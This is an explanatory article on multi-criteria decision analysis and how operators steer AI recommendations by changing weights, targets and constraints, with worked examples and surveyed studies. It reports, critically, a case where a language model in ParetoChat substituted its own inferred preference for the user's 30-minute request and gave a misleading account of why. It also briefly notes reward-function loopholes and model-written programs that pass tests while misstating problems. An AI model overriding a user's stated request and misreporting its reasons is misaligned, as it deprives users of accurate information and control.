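# Operator-adjustable decision criteria: steering AI recommendations by changing what they optimize

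## How a recommendation follows from criteria and weights

Many computer systems recommend one option out of several, such as a route, a supplier, a delivery schedule or a building site. Such a system compares the options on measurable criteria, such as cost or travel time, and combines the results into an overall score that it uses to rank them. A criterion's weight is the number that sets how much it counts in that score. When the criteria are operator-adjustable, the operator, meaning the person or organization entitled to change them, can raise the weight on cost, add a criterion that the designers left out, or set a limit that no option may cross. The system then works out a new recommendation. The operator may be the end user, such as a traveller setting preferences in a route planner, or an agency, firm or platform whose choices affect other people.

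The method comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research. *Short MCDM History*, by Steuer and Zionts, traces it to Benjamin Franklin, who allegedly wrote the arguments for and against a decision on two sides of a sheet of paper and struck out arguments of equal importance until only one side had any left. In 1955 Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson published the essence of goal programming, in which the user sets a target for each objective and the computer searches for the nearest attainable result. Bernard Roy's ELECTRE methods, which build a network of preferences between options, date from the mid-1960s. In 1976 a book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa established the theory of valuing options on several attributes, and in the same decade Thomas Saaty introduced the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which derives weights by comparing criteria in pairs.

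Most of the tools that grew out of this tradition contain no AI. *DARE*, a 2026 paper on decision support by Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, cites a review of 88 visualization tools for decision makers, five of which used AI methods. The tools usually rank options by a weighted sum of their scores on each criterion. In ValueCharts and LineUp, users adjust the weights and watch the ranking change. Language models have recently become a front end to this method, which has itself changed little.

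### The editing loop

The system scores each option on each criterion. A formula called an aggregation rule combines those scores with the weights to rank the options, and the system recommends the top one. Each time the operator inspects the recommendation and changes a weight or another setting, the system repeats the calculation.

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes such a loop, built at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, in which a language model connects the user to a conventional optimization program. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the model translates it into settings for the program, which may be weights, a target or bounds on a criterion. The program solves the problem, and the model then outputs the result, an explanation of how it interpreted the request, and a prompt for comments.

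In one worked session, the user had to choose among 14 delivery plans without seeing the list. The plans ranged from €101,000 with an average delivery time of 30 minutes to €5,000 with an average of about 50 minutes. The user first asked for a balance of cost and speed. The model set equal weights, and the program returned a plan at €9,000 and 36 minutes. The user then asked for a time of around 30 minutes. The model set 30 minutes as a target, which led to a plan at €25,000 and 34 minutes. The user found the extra cost too high and asked for something in between. The model kept the equal weights and limited the search to plans between the first two. This produced a plan at €14,000 and 35 minutes, which the user saved.

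In the middle round, the list included a plan with a time of exactly 30 minutes, at €100,000. The model offered a 34-minute plan instead and told the user that it had searched for a time as close as possible to 30. Ceyhan's explanation is that the user had asked for balance in the previous round and so would not want an extreme plan. That is probably right about this user, but the reply gave the user no way of learning that a 30-minute plan existed. The steering error, which is the distance between the result an operator asked for and the result the system gave, was four minutes here, and the model gave a misleading account of its cause.

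If an operator rejects one plan but leaves the criteria alone, the system will rank later plans the same way, whereas a new weight applies to every ranking from then on. Ceyhan builds this distinction into the software. A request for a new solution produces new settings, while a comment on a displayed solution is saved in that solution's record. Some remarks do both, such as "This is too expensive, try something faster," which the system treats as both a complaint and an instruction. The system also passes earlier reactions to the model as context for the next settings, so a run of rejections may shift the criteria even if the operator never explicitly edited them.

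### What an operator may change

Reweighting is the mildest edit because it changes only how much the existing criteria count. Adding or removing a criterion changes the list of criteria, and adding one requires data on how every option performs on it. A hard constraint, such as a budget ceiling, is a limit that an option must meet whatever its other merits. Options that fail it are removed before any weighing begins.

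Who can make these edits also varies. The developer decides which aggregation rules exist and which controls appear on the screen. The organization that deploys the software usually chooses the criteria. The end user can change only what these two leave open. In ParetoChat, the user can shift weights and set targets and bounds for the listed objectives, but cannot add other constraints or change the problem definition, and whoever installs the system supplies the list. Ceyhan explains that this narrow scope lets the same interface serve many different problems and solvers with very little extra information. As a result, a concern missing from the list, such as courier safety, stays out of the calculation however often the user mentions it.

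Chatzimparmpas and Dimara object to this division of labour on wider grounds. Decision-support tools assume that people can specify their criteria at the outset, but in many serious decisions they cannot. Officials who plan a vaccination campaign or allocate aid in a crisis discover some criteria along the way and revise others as the law, the evidence or public opinion changes. If so, sliders over a fixed list of criteria help only late in the process, once the criteria are settled.

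### The weighted sum

The commonest aggregation rule multiplies each score by its weight and adds up:

score(a) = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(a)

Here a is an option, sᵢ(a) is its score on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. Minutes and dollars cannot be added, so the system first converts every criterion to a common scale. *Understanding the Role of User Interface for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, a 2021 study of weight controls by Hong, Kocielnik and colleagues, uses the usual conversion, which gives 0 to the worst value among the options present, 1 to the best, and proportionate scores to those in between.

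Suppose a relief agency has to choose one of three sites for a shelter and cares about travel time and cost.

| Shelter | Travel time | Cost | Time score | Cost score | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | $100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 20 minutes | $60,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 30 minutes | $90,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With equal weights, the system recommends B. It would not recommend Shelter C at any weights, because B is both nearer and cheaper. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A and B are Pareto-optimal, but C is not. C would become Pareto-optimal if the agency added the number of beds as a third criterion and C had the most.

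If the agency gives time a weight of w and cost a weight of 1 − w, Shelter A scores w and Shelter B scores 0.5w + (1 − w), or 1 − 0.5w. A scores higher when w is above 2/3 and B scores higher when w is below it, so the recommendation changes only when w crosses 2/3. An operator who moves the slider from 0.50 to 0.65 brings the scores closer together, but the system still recommends B. Moving the slider from 0.65 to 0.70 changes the recommendation to A.

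The design of the control can hide the point at which the recommendation changes. Hong and colleagues distinguish controls that set each criterion separately, controls that divide 100 percent among the criteria, and controls that compare criteria two at a time, which need ten handles for five criteria. With separate controls, the software divides each setting by the total, so users may not have a clear idea of the resulting weights. Suppose a five-step scale counts as the numbers 1 to 5, and both criteria are set to 3. If the agency raises time to the maximum of 5, the weight on time becomes 5/8, or 0.625, which is still below the 2/3 needed for A to overtake B. A comes first only if the agency also lowers cost to 2, which raises the weight on time to 5/7. An operator who turns a criterion up to "very important" and sees no effect could reasonably conclude that the control is broken.

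### How sensitive a ranking is to its weights

*A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), a study of retired coal sites in the United States, uses a general formula to find the flip point. The smallest change in a single weight that reverses the ranking of two options is the gap between their overall scores divided by the gap between their scores on that criterion. For shelters A and B at equal weights, this is 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 0.5. The weight on time must rise from 0.5 to 1.0 while cost stays at 0.5. When the system rescales the two weights to add up to 1, the weight on time is 2/3, as before. Sometimes no possible change to a single weight can reverse a ranking. To lift C above B by changing only the weight on time, the agency would have to cut it by 1.25, but the weight is only 0.5 and cannot go below zero.

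Analysts can use such calculations to tell an operator what a recommendation depends on. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) varied the scores of its options by up to 10 percent in 10,000 random trials, later varied the weights too, and found that the preferred option generally stayed first. It also found that this option stays best unless the weight on cost exceeds the combined weights on local jobs, two measures of queueing, and customer satisfaction. A decision maker can dispute a condition like that, but not a bare score of 0.75. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes this kind of sensitivity analysis as the most important thing the method makes possible.

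A criterion's influence on a ranking depends on how much the options differ on it, as well as on its weight. If every option scores about the same on safety, safety may carry half the total weight and never alter the order. *Applying Data Driven Decision Making to rank Vocational and Educational Training Programs* (2024) reports a similar mismatch between weight and influence. A panel of experts had set the weights, but a slight change to one criterion would disturb the final ranking far more than the same change to two others, in a pattern that did not follow those weights. Two more criteria hardly affected the final score. Operators therefore cannot tell from the weights alone which edits are risky.

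### Options that no weighting can reach

A weighted sum can rule out a good compromise no matter how the weights are set. Suppose three options have scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The third is Pareto-optimal, since each of the others is worse than it on one criterion, and many people would choose it as a compromise. With weights that sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.45, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 0.5, so an operator could try every slider setting without the compromise being recommended. If it had scored 0.55 on both criteria, it would have come first for weights between 0.45 and 0.55.

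The reason is geometric. If the options are plotted with one criterion on each axis, choosing the one with the best weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line in from the best corner until it touches an option. Changing the weights tilts the line, but no tilt makes it first touch an option that sits in a dent behind the segment joining two others. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, points out that this happens easily when the options form a short list with gaps in it, as shelters and delivery plans do.

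Another aggregation rule, the weighted Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule, can pick the compromise in the dent. It measures how far each option falls short of the ideal point, here (1, 1), multiplies each shortfall by the weight of its criterion, and picks the option whose worst weighted shortfall is smallest. At equal weights, each extreme option has a worst weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the compromise has 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 and comes first. It remains first for any weight between about 0.355 and 0.645. Changing the rule doesn't change the recommendation for the shelters, where A still overtakes B at a weight of 2/3.

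Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, compared the weighted sum with the worst-shortfall rule on curves of Pareto-optimal designs, using 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99. On a curve with a dent, the weighted sum chose one of the two endpoints at every weight, although the balanced design lay in the middle. The worst-shortfall rule, with a small extra term to break ties, chose designs along almost the whole curve. *SURF* (2026), which proposes a way of spacing weights, reports the same pattern on two other dented curves, where evenly spaced weights produced 2 distinct results under the weighted sum and 16 under the worst-shortfall rule.

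Those curves were built to have dents, and real sets of options may not have them. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that improves the software around AI agents by generating variants and keeping the good ones. This system, too, scores variants by their worst weighted shortfall, but the criteria hardly conflicted on its benchmarks. In one test, only two variants were Pareto-optimal in the early rounds, and by the last round a single variant was best on both criteria, so there were no good variants in a dent to find. The mathematical limit on weighted sums is certain, but how often it makes an operator miss a good option depends on the options.

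In its pure form, the worst-shortfall rule can rank two options equally even when one is plainly better. At equal weights, for example, (0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.9) both have a worst shortfall of 0.275, so the rule may return either. Wierzbicki therefore advises extreme care with the pure form. The standard fix adds a small fraction of the sum of all the shortfalls, just enough to break such ties.

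The meaning of a weight also depends on the rule. In a weighted sum, it sets a rate of exchange between criteria, so a large enough gain on one always makes up for a loss on another. Under the worst-shortfall rule, it scales the shortfall on one criterion, and an option's strengths hardly count until its weakest point improves. Frommann concludes that the choice of rule expresses a preference and should follow from the logic of the decision. He also tested verbal rules with an adjustable target. In one version, a rule that penalized any poor score outweighed the rule favoring designs closer to the target, so moving the target barely changed the result. The operator of an editable system can usually adjust the weights or the target, but the developer has already chosen the rule, which determines how much effect those adjustments can have.

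### Reference points

An operator need not use weights. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, showed that any point in the space of outcomes can replace weights, even if no option attains it. The operator specifies the results they want, called aspiration levels, and the system looks for the Pareto-optimal option that best meets them.

Suppose the agency asks for a shelter within 12 minutes at $80,000, and none exists. On the 0-to-1 scales, these targets are 0.9 for time and 0.5 for cost, so they lie 0.1 and 0.5 below the best possible score. The system divides each miss by that distance. Shelter A misses the cost target by 0.5, which is one unit, and B misses the time target by 0.4, which is four. A's worst miss is smaller, so A comes first. If the agency had asked for 15 minutes and $70,000, both targets would be 0.75, A would miss by three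 units and B by one, and B would come first. Making a target more demanding therefore has the same effect as increasing that criterion's weight. Wierzbicki gives the exact conversion, in which the ratio of two weights is the inverse of the ratio of the distances between the targets and the best values. The request for 12 minutes and $80,000 corresponds to weights of five to one in favour of time, or a time weight of 0.83, which is well past the flip point.

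Wierzbicki's method differs from the older goal programming when an available option is better than the target. Suppose the agency asks for 30 minutes and $90,000, which is exactly what shelter C offers. Goal programming minimizes the distance to the target, so it returns C. Wierzbicki's method treats the target as something to reach or surpass, so it returns B, which is nearer and cheaper than the agency asked for. The operator can also see whether the target was within reach, because the sign of the final value shows whether the chosen option exceeds the target or falls short of it.

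In a review of such methods, Ceyhan notes that aspiration levels, such as 12 minutes, are often easier for an agency to interpret than abstract weights, such as 0.83. NIMBUS, a related method, requires even less arithmetic. The user looks at the current result and marks each criterion as one to improve, improve up to a stated level, keep as it is, allow to worsen, or let change freely.

Wierzbicki assumes that preferences change while people work on a decision. He also holds that a program should accept simple instructions and not try to outguess its user by modelling their preferences. ParetoChat broke this principle when it inferred a lasting wish for balance from a request for 30 minutes. A strict reference-point program with 30 minutes as its only target would have returned the €100,000 plan, and the user would have seen what 30 minutes cost.

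### Hard constraints

A cost ceiling of $95,000 eliminates shelter A, no matter how much weight time receives. A time ceiling of 15 minutes leaves only A, which would then rank first even if it cost ten million dollars instead of $100,000. Together, the two ceilings eliminate every shelter. Constraints suit requirements that nothing should offset, such as a legal limit. A weighted sum is unsuitable for these requirements because it lets a low enough price compensate for anything.

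Limits can also exclude better options by accident. ParetoChat lets users set both a minimum and a maximum for a criterion, which is how it handled the request for a plan "in between". Ceyhan acknowledges that the program may then return an option that another one beats outright. In the shelter example, an agency that asks for an option costing between $80,000 and $95,000 gets C, even though B is better, because B costs less than $80,000. Removing options can even change the order of those that remain, an effect called rank reversal, if the system rescales the scores afterwards.

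Many limits that people write down as absolute are really wishes. Wierzbicki urges modellers to separate the constraints that nobody can violate from those that express a wish, and to treat the wishes as objectives, each with an aspiration level, or target. An agency that enters "no more than $95,000" because last year's shelter cost about that much has stated a wish. If the agency enters the same figure as an aspiration level, shelter A, which is $5,000 over the target but ten minutes nearer than B, stays under consideration.

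## Finding out what weights people mean

In the shelter example, the relief agency gets shelter B if it weights travel time at 0.65 and shelter A if the weight is 0.70. Few people could say which number describes what they care about. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out a person's criteria and weights. Some procedures require the person to give a number. Others require them only to choose between two options or complain about one. In the newest, a program infers the person's aims from their work. Two procedures can give different weights for the same person.

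### Direct weights

People can set weights with sliders in seconds, but the type of control influences the weights they choose. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, in *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, had 121 people adjust how much film recommendations should favour diversity, novelty and relevance to their taste. People who used sliders gave relevance an average weight of 0.508, while those who used plus and minus buttons to hand out a small stock of virtual coins gave it 0.415. The groups had started from much the same weights, so the difference arose as they used the controls. The group with the buttons also rated its recommendations lower.

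In each round, participants also saw a second list that ignored their weights and maximized only predicted relevance. They gave that list 3.36 stars on average and the list built from their weights 2.78. People seem to have asked for more diversity and novelty than they wanted in a film for that evening. Dokoupil and colleagues think the extra variety might benefit users over months of use, which a 15-minute session cannot show.

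### Swing weights and the range of the options

People can't say how much cost should count without knowing how much the costs differ, so swing weighting includes the difference in the question. An analyst describes an imaginary shelter with the worst value on every criterion, here 30 minutes and $100,000, and asks which criterion the agency would most like to move to its best value. That move, or swing, gets 100 points. The agency rates the other swings relative to it, and the program divides each rating by the total to get the weights. Suppose the agency gives 100 points to cutting the journey from 30 minutes to 10 and 60 points to cutting the cost from $100,000 to $60,000. Time then has a weight of 0.625 and cost 0.375, so B scores 0.69 and A scores 0.63.

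Now suppose shelter C, the one 30 minutes away, drops off the list. The range in travel time shrinks from 20 minutes to 10, so travel time should get half as many points. The ratings become 50 and 60, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55, and B still wins. If the agency keeps its old weights, however, A wins by 0.625 to 0.375, so removing an option that could never have come first reverses the recommendation.

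Experiments show that people tend to keep their old weights when the ranges change. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires. The error was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people stated ratios directly. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they don't adjust. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists the results of eight such studies. The average index was 0.34 both in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiment and in a 2005 experiment by Gedenk and Sattler. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of their six experiments.

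How the question is asked makes a large difference. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off weights. In the trade-off method, people say how much of one criterion they would give up for a gain on another. If the agency would pay up to $60,000 to cut the journey from 30 minutes to 10, that cut is worth one and a half times the $40,000 range in cost, so time gets a weight of 0.6.

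Even an index of 0.62 can leave a bad recommendation unchanged. Monat imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and splits the rest equally among fuel economy, performance and style. The prices of the three cars differ by only $200. The Cavalier is the cheapest, and the Accord is the most expensive but the best on everything else. When the program spreads the $200 difference over the full scale, the Cavalier wins by 7.0 to 3.0. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 0.18, and the Accord would win easily. With an index of 0.62, the weight falls only to 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat built the example to show the problem and acknowledges that in many cases under-adjustment does not affect the conclusion.

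These results may mean that people make a mistake and need better questions. Alternatively, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* that people already have a plausible range in mind when they call a criterion important, and see no reason to change their answer because a list of options has changed. Monat takes this second view and would fix the ends of each scale in advance, at values the decision maker considers very good and very bad, so that ordinary importance weights suffice. For example, on a scale from $4,000 to $6,000, televisions priced from $5,050 to $5,200 score between 4 and 4.75 out of 10, while the usual conversion would spread them from 0 to 10.

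This protects the ranking when options are added or removed, but it also means that the ends of the scale, like the weights, affect how much each criterion counts. A buyer who widens the price scale to run from $2,000 to $8,000 cuts the influence of price to a third without changing its weight.

### Pairwise comparison in the analytic hierarchy process

In Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a person compares the criteria in pairs and rates how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose the agency has added the number of beds as a third criterion. It rates time as three times as important as cost, cost as twice as important as beds, and time as four times as important as beds. The program fills in the reverse comparisons with reciprocals, such as 1/3 for cost relative to time.

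| | Time | Cost | Beds | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.238 |
| Beds | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.136 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, so multiplying them by the matrix enlarges them all by the same factor, λmax. With three criteria, the program uses a shortcut. It multiplies the entries in each row, takes the cube root of each product and rescales the three results (2.289, 0.874 and 0.5) to add up to 1.

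The agency's answers do not quite agree. If time is three times as important as cost, and cost twice as important as beds, time should be six times as important as beds, and the agency said four. For n criteria, λmax equals n when the answers agree perfectly and exceeds it otherwise. Saaty's consistency index measures the excess:

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

Here λmax is 3.018, so CI is 0.018/2, or 0.009. The consistency ratio (CR) is CI divided by the random index (RI), the average CI of matrices filled in at random. For three criteria RI is about 0.58, so CR is 0.016, well under the usual limit of 0.10. If the agency had called time and beds equally important, λmax would have been 3.367, CI 0.184 and CR 0.32, and the analyst would have asked the agency to reconsider its comparisons.

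A low ratio shows only that the answers fit together. If the agency's other two answers stayed fixed, its answer comparing time with beds could be any whole number from 3 to 9 and still pass, but the weight on time would range from 0.59 to 0.71. The usual question also leaves out the range of the options, so a person can make the range error in every answer and still be perfectly consistent.

The number of questions also grows quickly, from 3 for three criteria to 10 for five and 45 for ten, and people dislike answering them. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) cite a comparison by Aloysius and colleagues in which explicit trade-offs made users less willing to accept a decision-support system. Users also felt more effort and conflict, and thought the system was less accurate, whether or not it was. But in Fischer's experiments,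 questions about trade-offs produced the weights that responded best to the range.

### Learning weights from choices

People who can't say how much weight they give to time may still know which of two shelters they would choose. Suppose the program asks the agency to choose between two imaginary shelters, X at 15 minutes and $90,000, and Y at 25 minutes and $60,000. If the weight on time is w and the weight on cost is 1 − w, X scores 0.25 + 0.5w and Y scores 1 − 0.75w on the scales used for shelters A, B and C. X scores higher when w is above 0.6. The agency picks X, which suggests that its own w is in that range.

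One way to use the answer is minimax regret. The regret of a recommendation at a given weight is the amount by which its score falls short of the best option's score. The program recommends the option whose largest regret, across all the weights still possible, is smallest. Before the question, w could be anything from 0 to 1. A's largest regret was 1 and B's was 0.5, so the program recommended B. The agency's answer removes every weight below 0.6. A's largest regret drops to 0.1 and B's stays at 0.5, so the program switches to A. If the agency had picked Y, B would have been best at every remaining weight and the questions could have stopped.

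Bayesian updating treats the answer as evidence and rules nothing out. Say the program starts by considering weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 equally likely. It also needs a model of how often people choose against their own weights, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(X over Y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(score of X − score of Y)))

β measures how reliably people pick the option with the higher score. If β is 8, a person picks X 88 percent of the time when their weight on time is 0.8, 27 percent when it is 0.5, and 5 percent when it is 0.3. After the agency picks X, the program multiplies these percentages by the starting probabilities of the three weights and rescales the results, which gives new probabilities of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04. The average weight on time rises from 0.53 to 0.71, past the flip point of 2/3, so A replaces B.

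If someone answers carelessly, minimax regret in this simple form permanently rules out the true weight, while in the Bayesian version later answers can correct the mistake. But the designer has to choose β for the Bayesian version, and if the value is too high, the program treats careless answers as firm evidence.

An operator can also judge policies one at a time instead of comparing them. In *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the operator is a system designer who sees the predicted results of a candidate policy on each criterion and marks it acceptable or not. The program chooses the mix of candidates in advance to make the estimated weights as precise as possible. After a fixed number of answers, it computes the weights that best explain them. Versions that adjusted the mix as the answers came in did no better. Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the final policy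 can fall short of the best one. One part of this limit comes from not knowing the weights, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. The other part comes from errors in predicting what each policy would do, and only more data on past behaviour can reduce it.

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of getting weights from people on one task. Hwang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to search houses for an object under any mix of five criteria, including speed, safety and thorough exploration, so new weights changed its behaviour without retraining. For scenarios such as a house with a sleeping child, people conveyed what they wanted by steering the robot themselves, comparing recordings of its runs, or writing an instruction that ChatGPT turned into weights. The researchers measured how closely these weights matched those set by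 experts, where 1 is a perfect match. They also showed people pairs of runs and counted how often people preferred the run made for the given scenario, which would happen half the time by chance.

| What people supplied | Match with expert weights | Preferred run was the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.935 | 65.0% |
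| 1 written instruction | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Comparing groups worked better because two runs made with the same weights show more clearly what those weights do. With single runs, people needed 500 comparisons to reach a match of 0.897. Human judges ranked the written instruction second even though it matched the experts poorly, so closeness to expert weights is a doubtful measure of whether people recognize the behaviour they asked for. Even the best method reached only 65 percent. Wang's and Hwang's methods both assume that people combine criteria in a weighted sum, and Hwang's also assumes that their weights stay fixed.

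### Critiquing examples

In example critiquing, the person responds to a real option with a request such as "Show me something like this but cheaper, and I don't mind a longer journey." The program looks for options that fit and updates its estimate of the person's preferences. A critique provides the same kind of information as a choice. If an agency turns down shelter A for something cheaper and then settles on B, it has shown that its weight on time is below 2/3.

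Chen (2008), in *User Decision Improvement and Trust Building in Product Recommender Systems*, tested the method on 28 people looking for a flat among 100 listings described by six criteria. They first searched with the critiquing function switched off and picked a favourite. Then they worked through four critiquing tasks, such as finding a flat 100 francs cheaper while accepting worse values on at most two other criteria, and picked again. Finally, they looked through all 100 flats and named the one they wanted most. In the initial search, 18 percent had found that flat, and 75 percent had found it after critiquing. Every participant changed at least one weight or acceptable value. Average confidence in the choice rose from 68.6 to 77.1 percent, a much smaller gain than the gain in accuracy.

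The experiment had no control group. The participants spent longer searching and saw more flats before their second choice, and that alone would probably have produced some of the improvement. They may also have stuck with a flat at the end because they had already chosen it twice.

### Inference from work in progress

*Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs almost no input from the user. It takes a screenshot of whatever the user is working on, and a model that reads images and text infers what the user is trying to achieve. The model produces a short list of objectives, each with a name, a description of a sentence or two, and a weight from 1 to 10. For a draft research paper, the list might contain "Enhance technical clarity" with a weight of 9 and "Strengthen evaluation presentation" with a weight of 8. The system adds the top objective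 to the instructions for the model that writes the feedback or builds a software tool, and to the instructions for the model that picks the best result. Users can select another objective from the list, rewrite one, add their own or delete any.

The system uses these weights to choose which objective to pursue, not to trade objectives off against each other as in a weighted sum. If clarity and evaluation are weighted 9 and 8, it pursues the objective with the 9 and sets the other aside.

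In a study with 14 people and 70 screenshots of their own work, participants rated the inferred objectives 2.04 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred the model's results with an inferred objective to its results without one in 71 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the kind of help. In a larger online study, 205 people supplied 410 screenshots and preferred the results with an objective in 66 to 71 percent of cases. But these participants had first picked the objective that mattered most to them from the top three or typed their own, so their choice accounts for some of that preference.

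Those picks can also be used to test the weights. People chose the objective with the highest weight 42.9 percent of the time, the next one 29.5 percent and the third 25.4 percent. Random choice among the three would have selected the top one a third of the time, so the weights are somewhat informative, but a system that acts on the top objective without asking will usually pick a different one from its user. Only about 2 percent typed their own objective. As Lam and colleagues point out, typing takes more effort than clicking, so this figure does not show that the list was right for the other 98 percent. The participants also chose which screenshots to send, and may have favoured tasks on which they expected AI to help.

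### Splitting, equalizing and anchoring

How finely criteria are divided can distort the weights people give them. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people the same three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six criteria. Under several weighting methods, objectives received significantly more weight when they were broken down further. The effect was somewhat weaker when the weights came from judgments of whole options. An agency that replaces "cost" with "rent" and "repairs" should expect people to give the two together more weight than they gave cost, even though they cover the same expenses.

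One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) bases a correction on this idea. Someone who weighs time against cost starts with half the weight on each. If cost is split into rent and repairs, the same person starts with two-thirds of the weight on money. The same habit produces the equalizing bias, the tendency to give criteria more similar weights than one's preferences justify. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan count it among the main biases in this field.

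Part of the evidence for both effects is weaker than it looks. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, show that averages over large groups drift toward equal weights and do not describe individuals. If one person weighs time and cost at 0.9 and 0.1 and another at 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each, which is far from either person's weights. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing a criterion can raise or lower its weight. It proposes that people's numbers mostly express the order of the criteria and only partly the strength of the preference. For example, if the agency ranks time above cost and gives them two points and one, cost gets a third of the weight. If it divides cost into rent and repairs, and gives time three points, rent two and repairs one, the two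 kinds of cost together get half.

The starting point of the questions also affects people's answers. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan had university students weigh criteria for choosing a means of transport, using swing weighting and SMART, an older rating method. The two methods start from different reference values, and the students' answers showed different degrees of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number they see. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) found a similar effect among 320 people at an earlier stage, when they judged how good each level of a criterion was. The analyst's starting value could change the options' overall scores. The distortion shrank when analysts added an opposing anchor or gave no starting value.

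### Objectives written by trial and error

Engineers who train a learning agent have to put numbers on what they want in much the same way. They write a reward function, a formula that gives the agent points at each step, and the agent learns to maximize its total points. Usually they train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the formula. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts doing this and found that they often misstated the task. Some formulas suited only the learning algorithm the expert had tried them on. Experts also tended to score each situation by how good it looked in isolation, although the agent maximizes the total. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery, which takes 20 steps, and 1 point for each step it spends in a safe area. It can earn 20 points by standing still in the safe area for 20 steps,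 so it never delivers anything.

Language models can now do some of this writing, and they make errors that are just as hard to see. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn a verbal description of a planning problem into an optimization program. Developers commonly judge such a program by whether it reaches the known best value on a test case. For the worst model tested, 31.1 percent of the programs that passed this check still misstated the problem. A model may, for instance, turn "exactly two" into "at most two". If the best plan in the test case uses two anyway, the result is correct, and the error appears only when the data change.

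### Whether there is a true weight to find

Many psychologists doubt that people already have the weights that all of these methods are supposed to recover. Pommeranz and colleagues summarize the view that people construct their preferences when asked for them, and that the question shapes the result. They cite experiments by Simon and colleagues in which people came to value an option's strong points more as they moved toward choosing it. Fischer and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the most prominent criterion when they chose between options than when they adjusted one option to match another. If people do construct their preferences this way, there may be no correct weight to compare an answer with when measuring its "error".

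The evidence partly supports the objection. Direct ratings, swings and trade-offs respond differently to the same change of range, and buttons produced different weights from sliders. But importance weights change little when the range shifts, and they would change more if people were inventing them entirely. People seem to bring a rough order of priorities to the task and make up much of the precision on the spot. The experiment on dividing criteria found that a new structure can change even that order.

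Defenders of elicitation can reply that a good procedure helps people form a weight they did not have before. One participant who tried Lam's system on their own writing said of a suggested goal, "I just didn't know until I saw it". Defenders then need a standard of success that does not depend on a hidden true weight. One such standard, from Chen's experiment, is whether people stand by their choice after they have seen every option. By that test, a procedure that changes someone's preferences may have succeeded. The test is hard to apply when there are thousands of options, or when the consequences take years to appear.

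Uncertainty about the weights matters to an operator only near a flip point. If swing weighting gives time a weight of 0.45 and a set of choices gives 0.60, the agency doesn't need to decide which is right, because B wins at both. If the two methods give 0.60 and 0.70, the flip point lies between them, and more questions about weights are unlikely to settle which option to choose. The agency would do better to compare A and B directly by asking whether arriving ten minutes sooner is worth $40,000.

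## Adding a criterion the system lacks

Adjusting the weights cannot make up for a missing criterion that matters. Suppose shelter C has 100 beds, B has 50 and A has 40. C cannot come first on travel time and cost alone, whatever their weights. If the agency adds the number of beds and weights the three criteria equally, B scores 0.56, C 0.42 and A 0.33. B still comes first, but C would overtake it with more than about 43 percent of the weight on beds and the rest split equally between the other two criteria.

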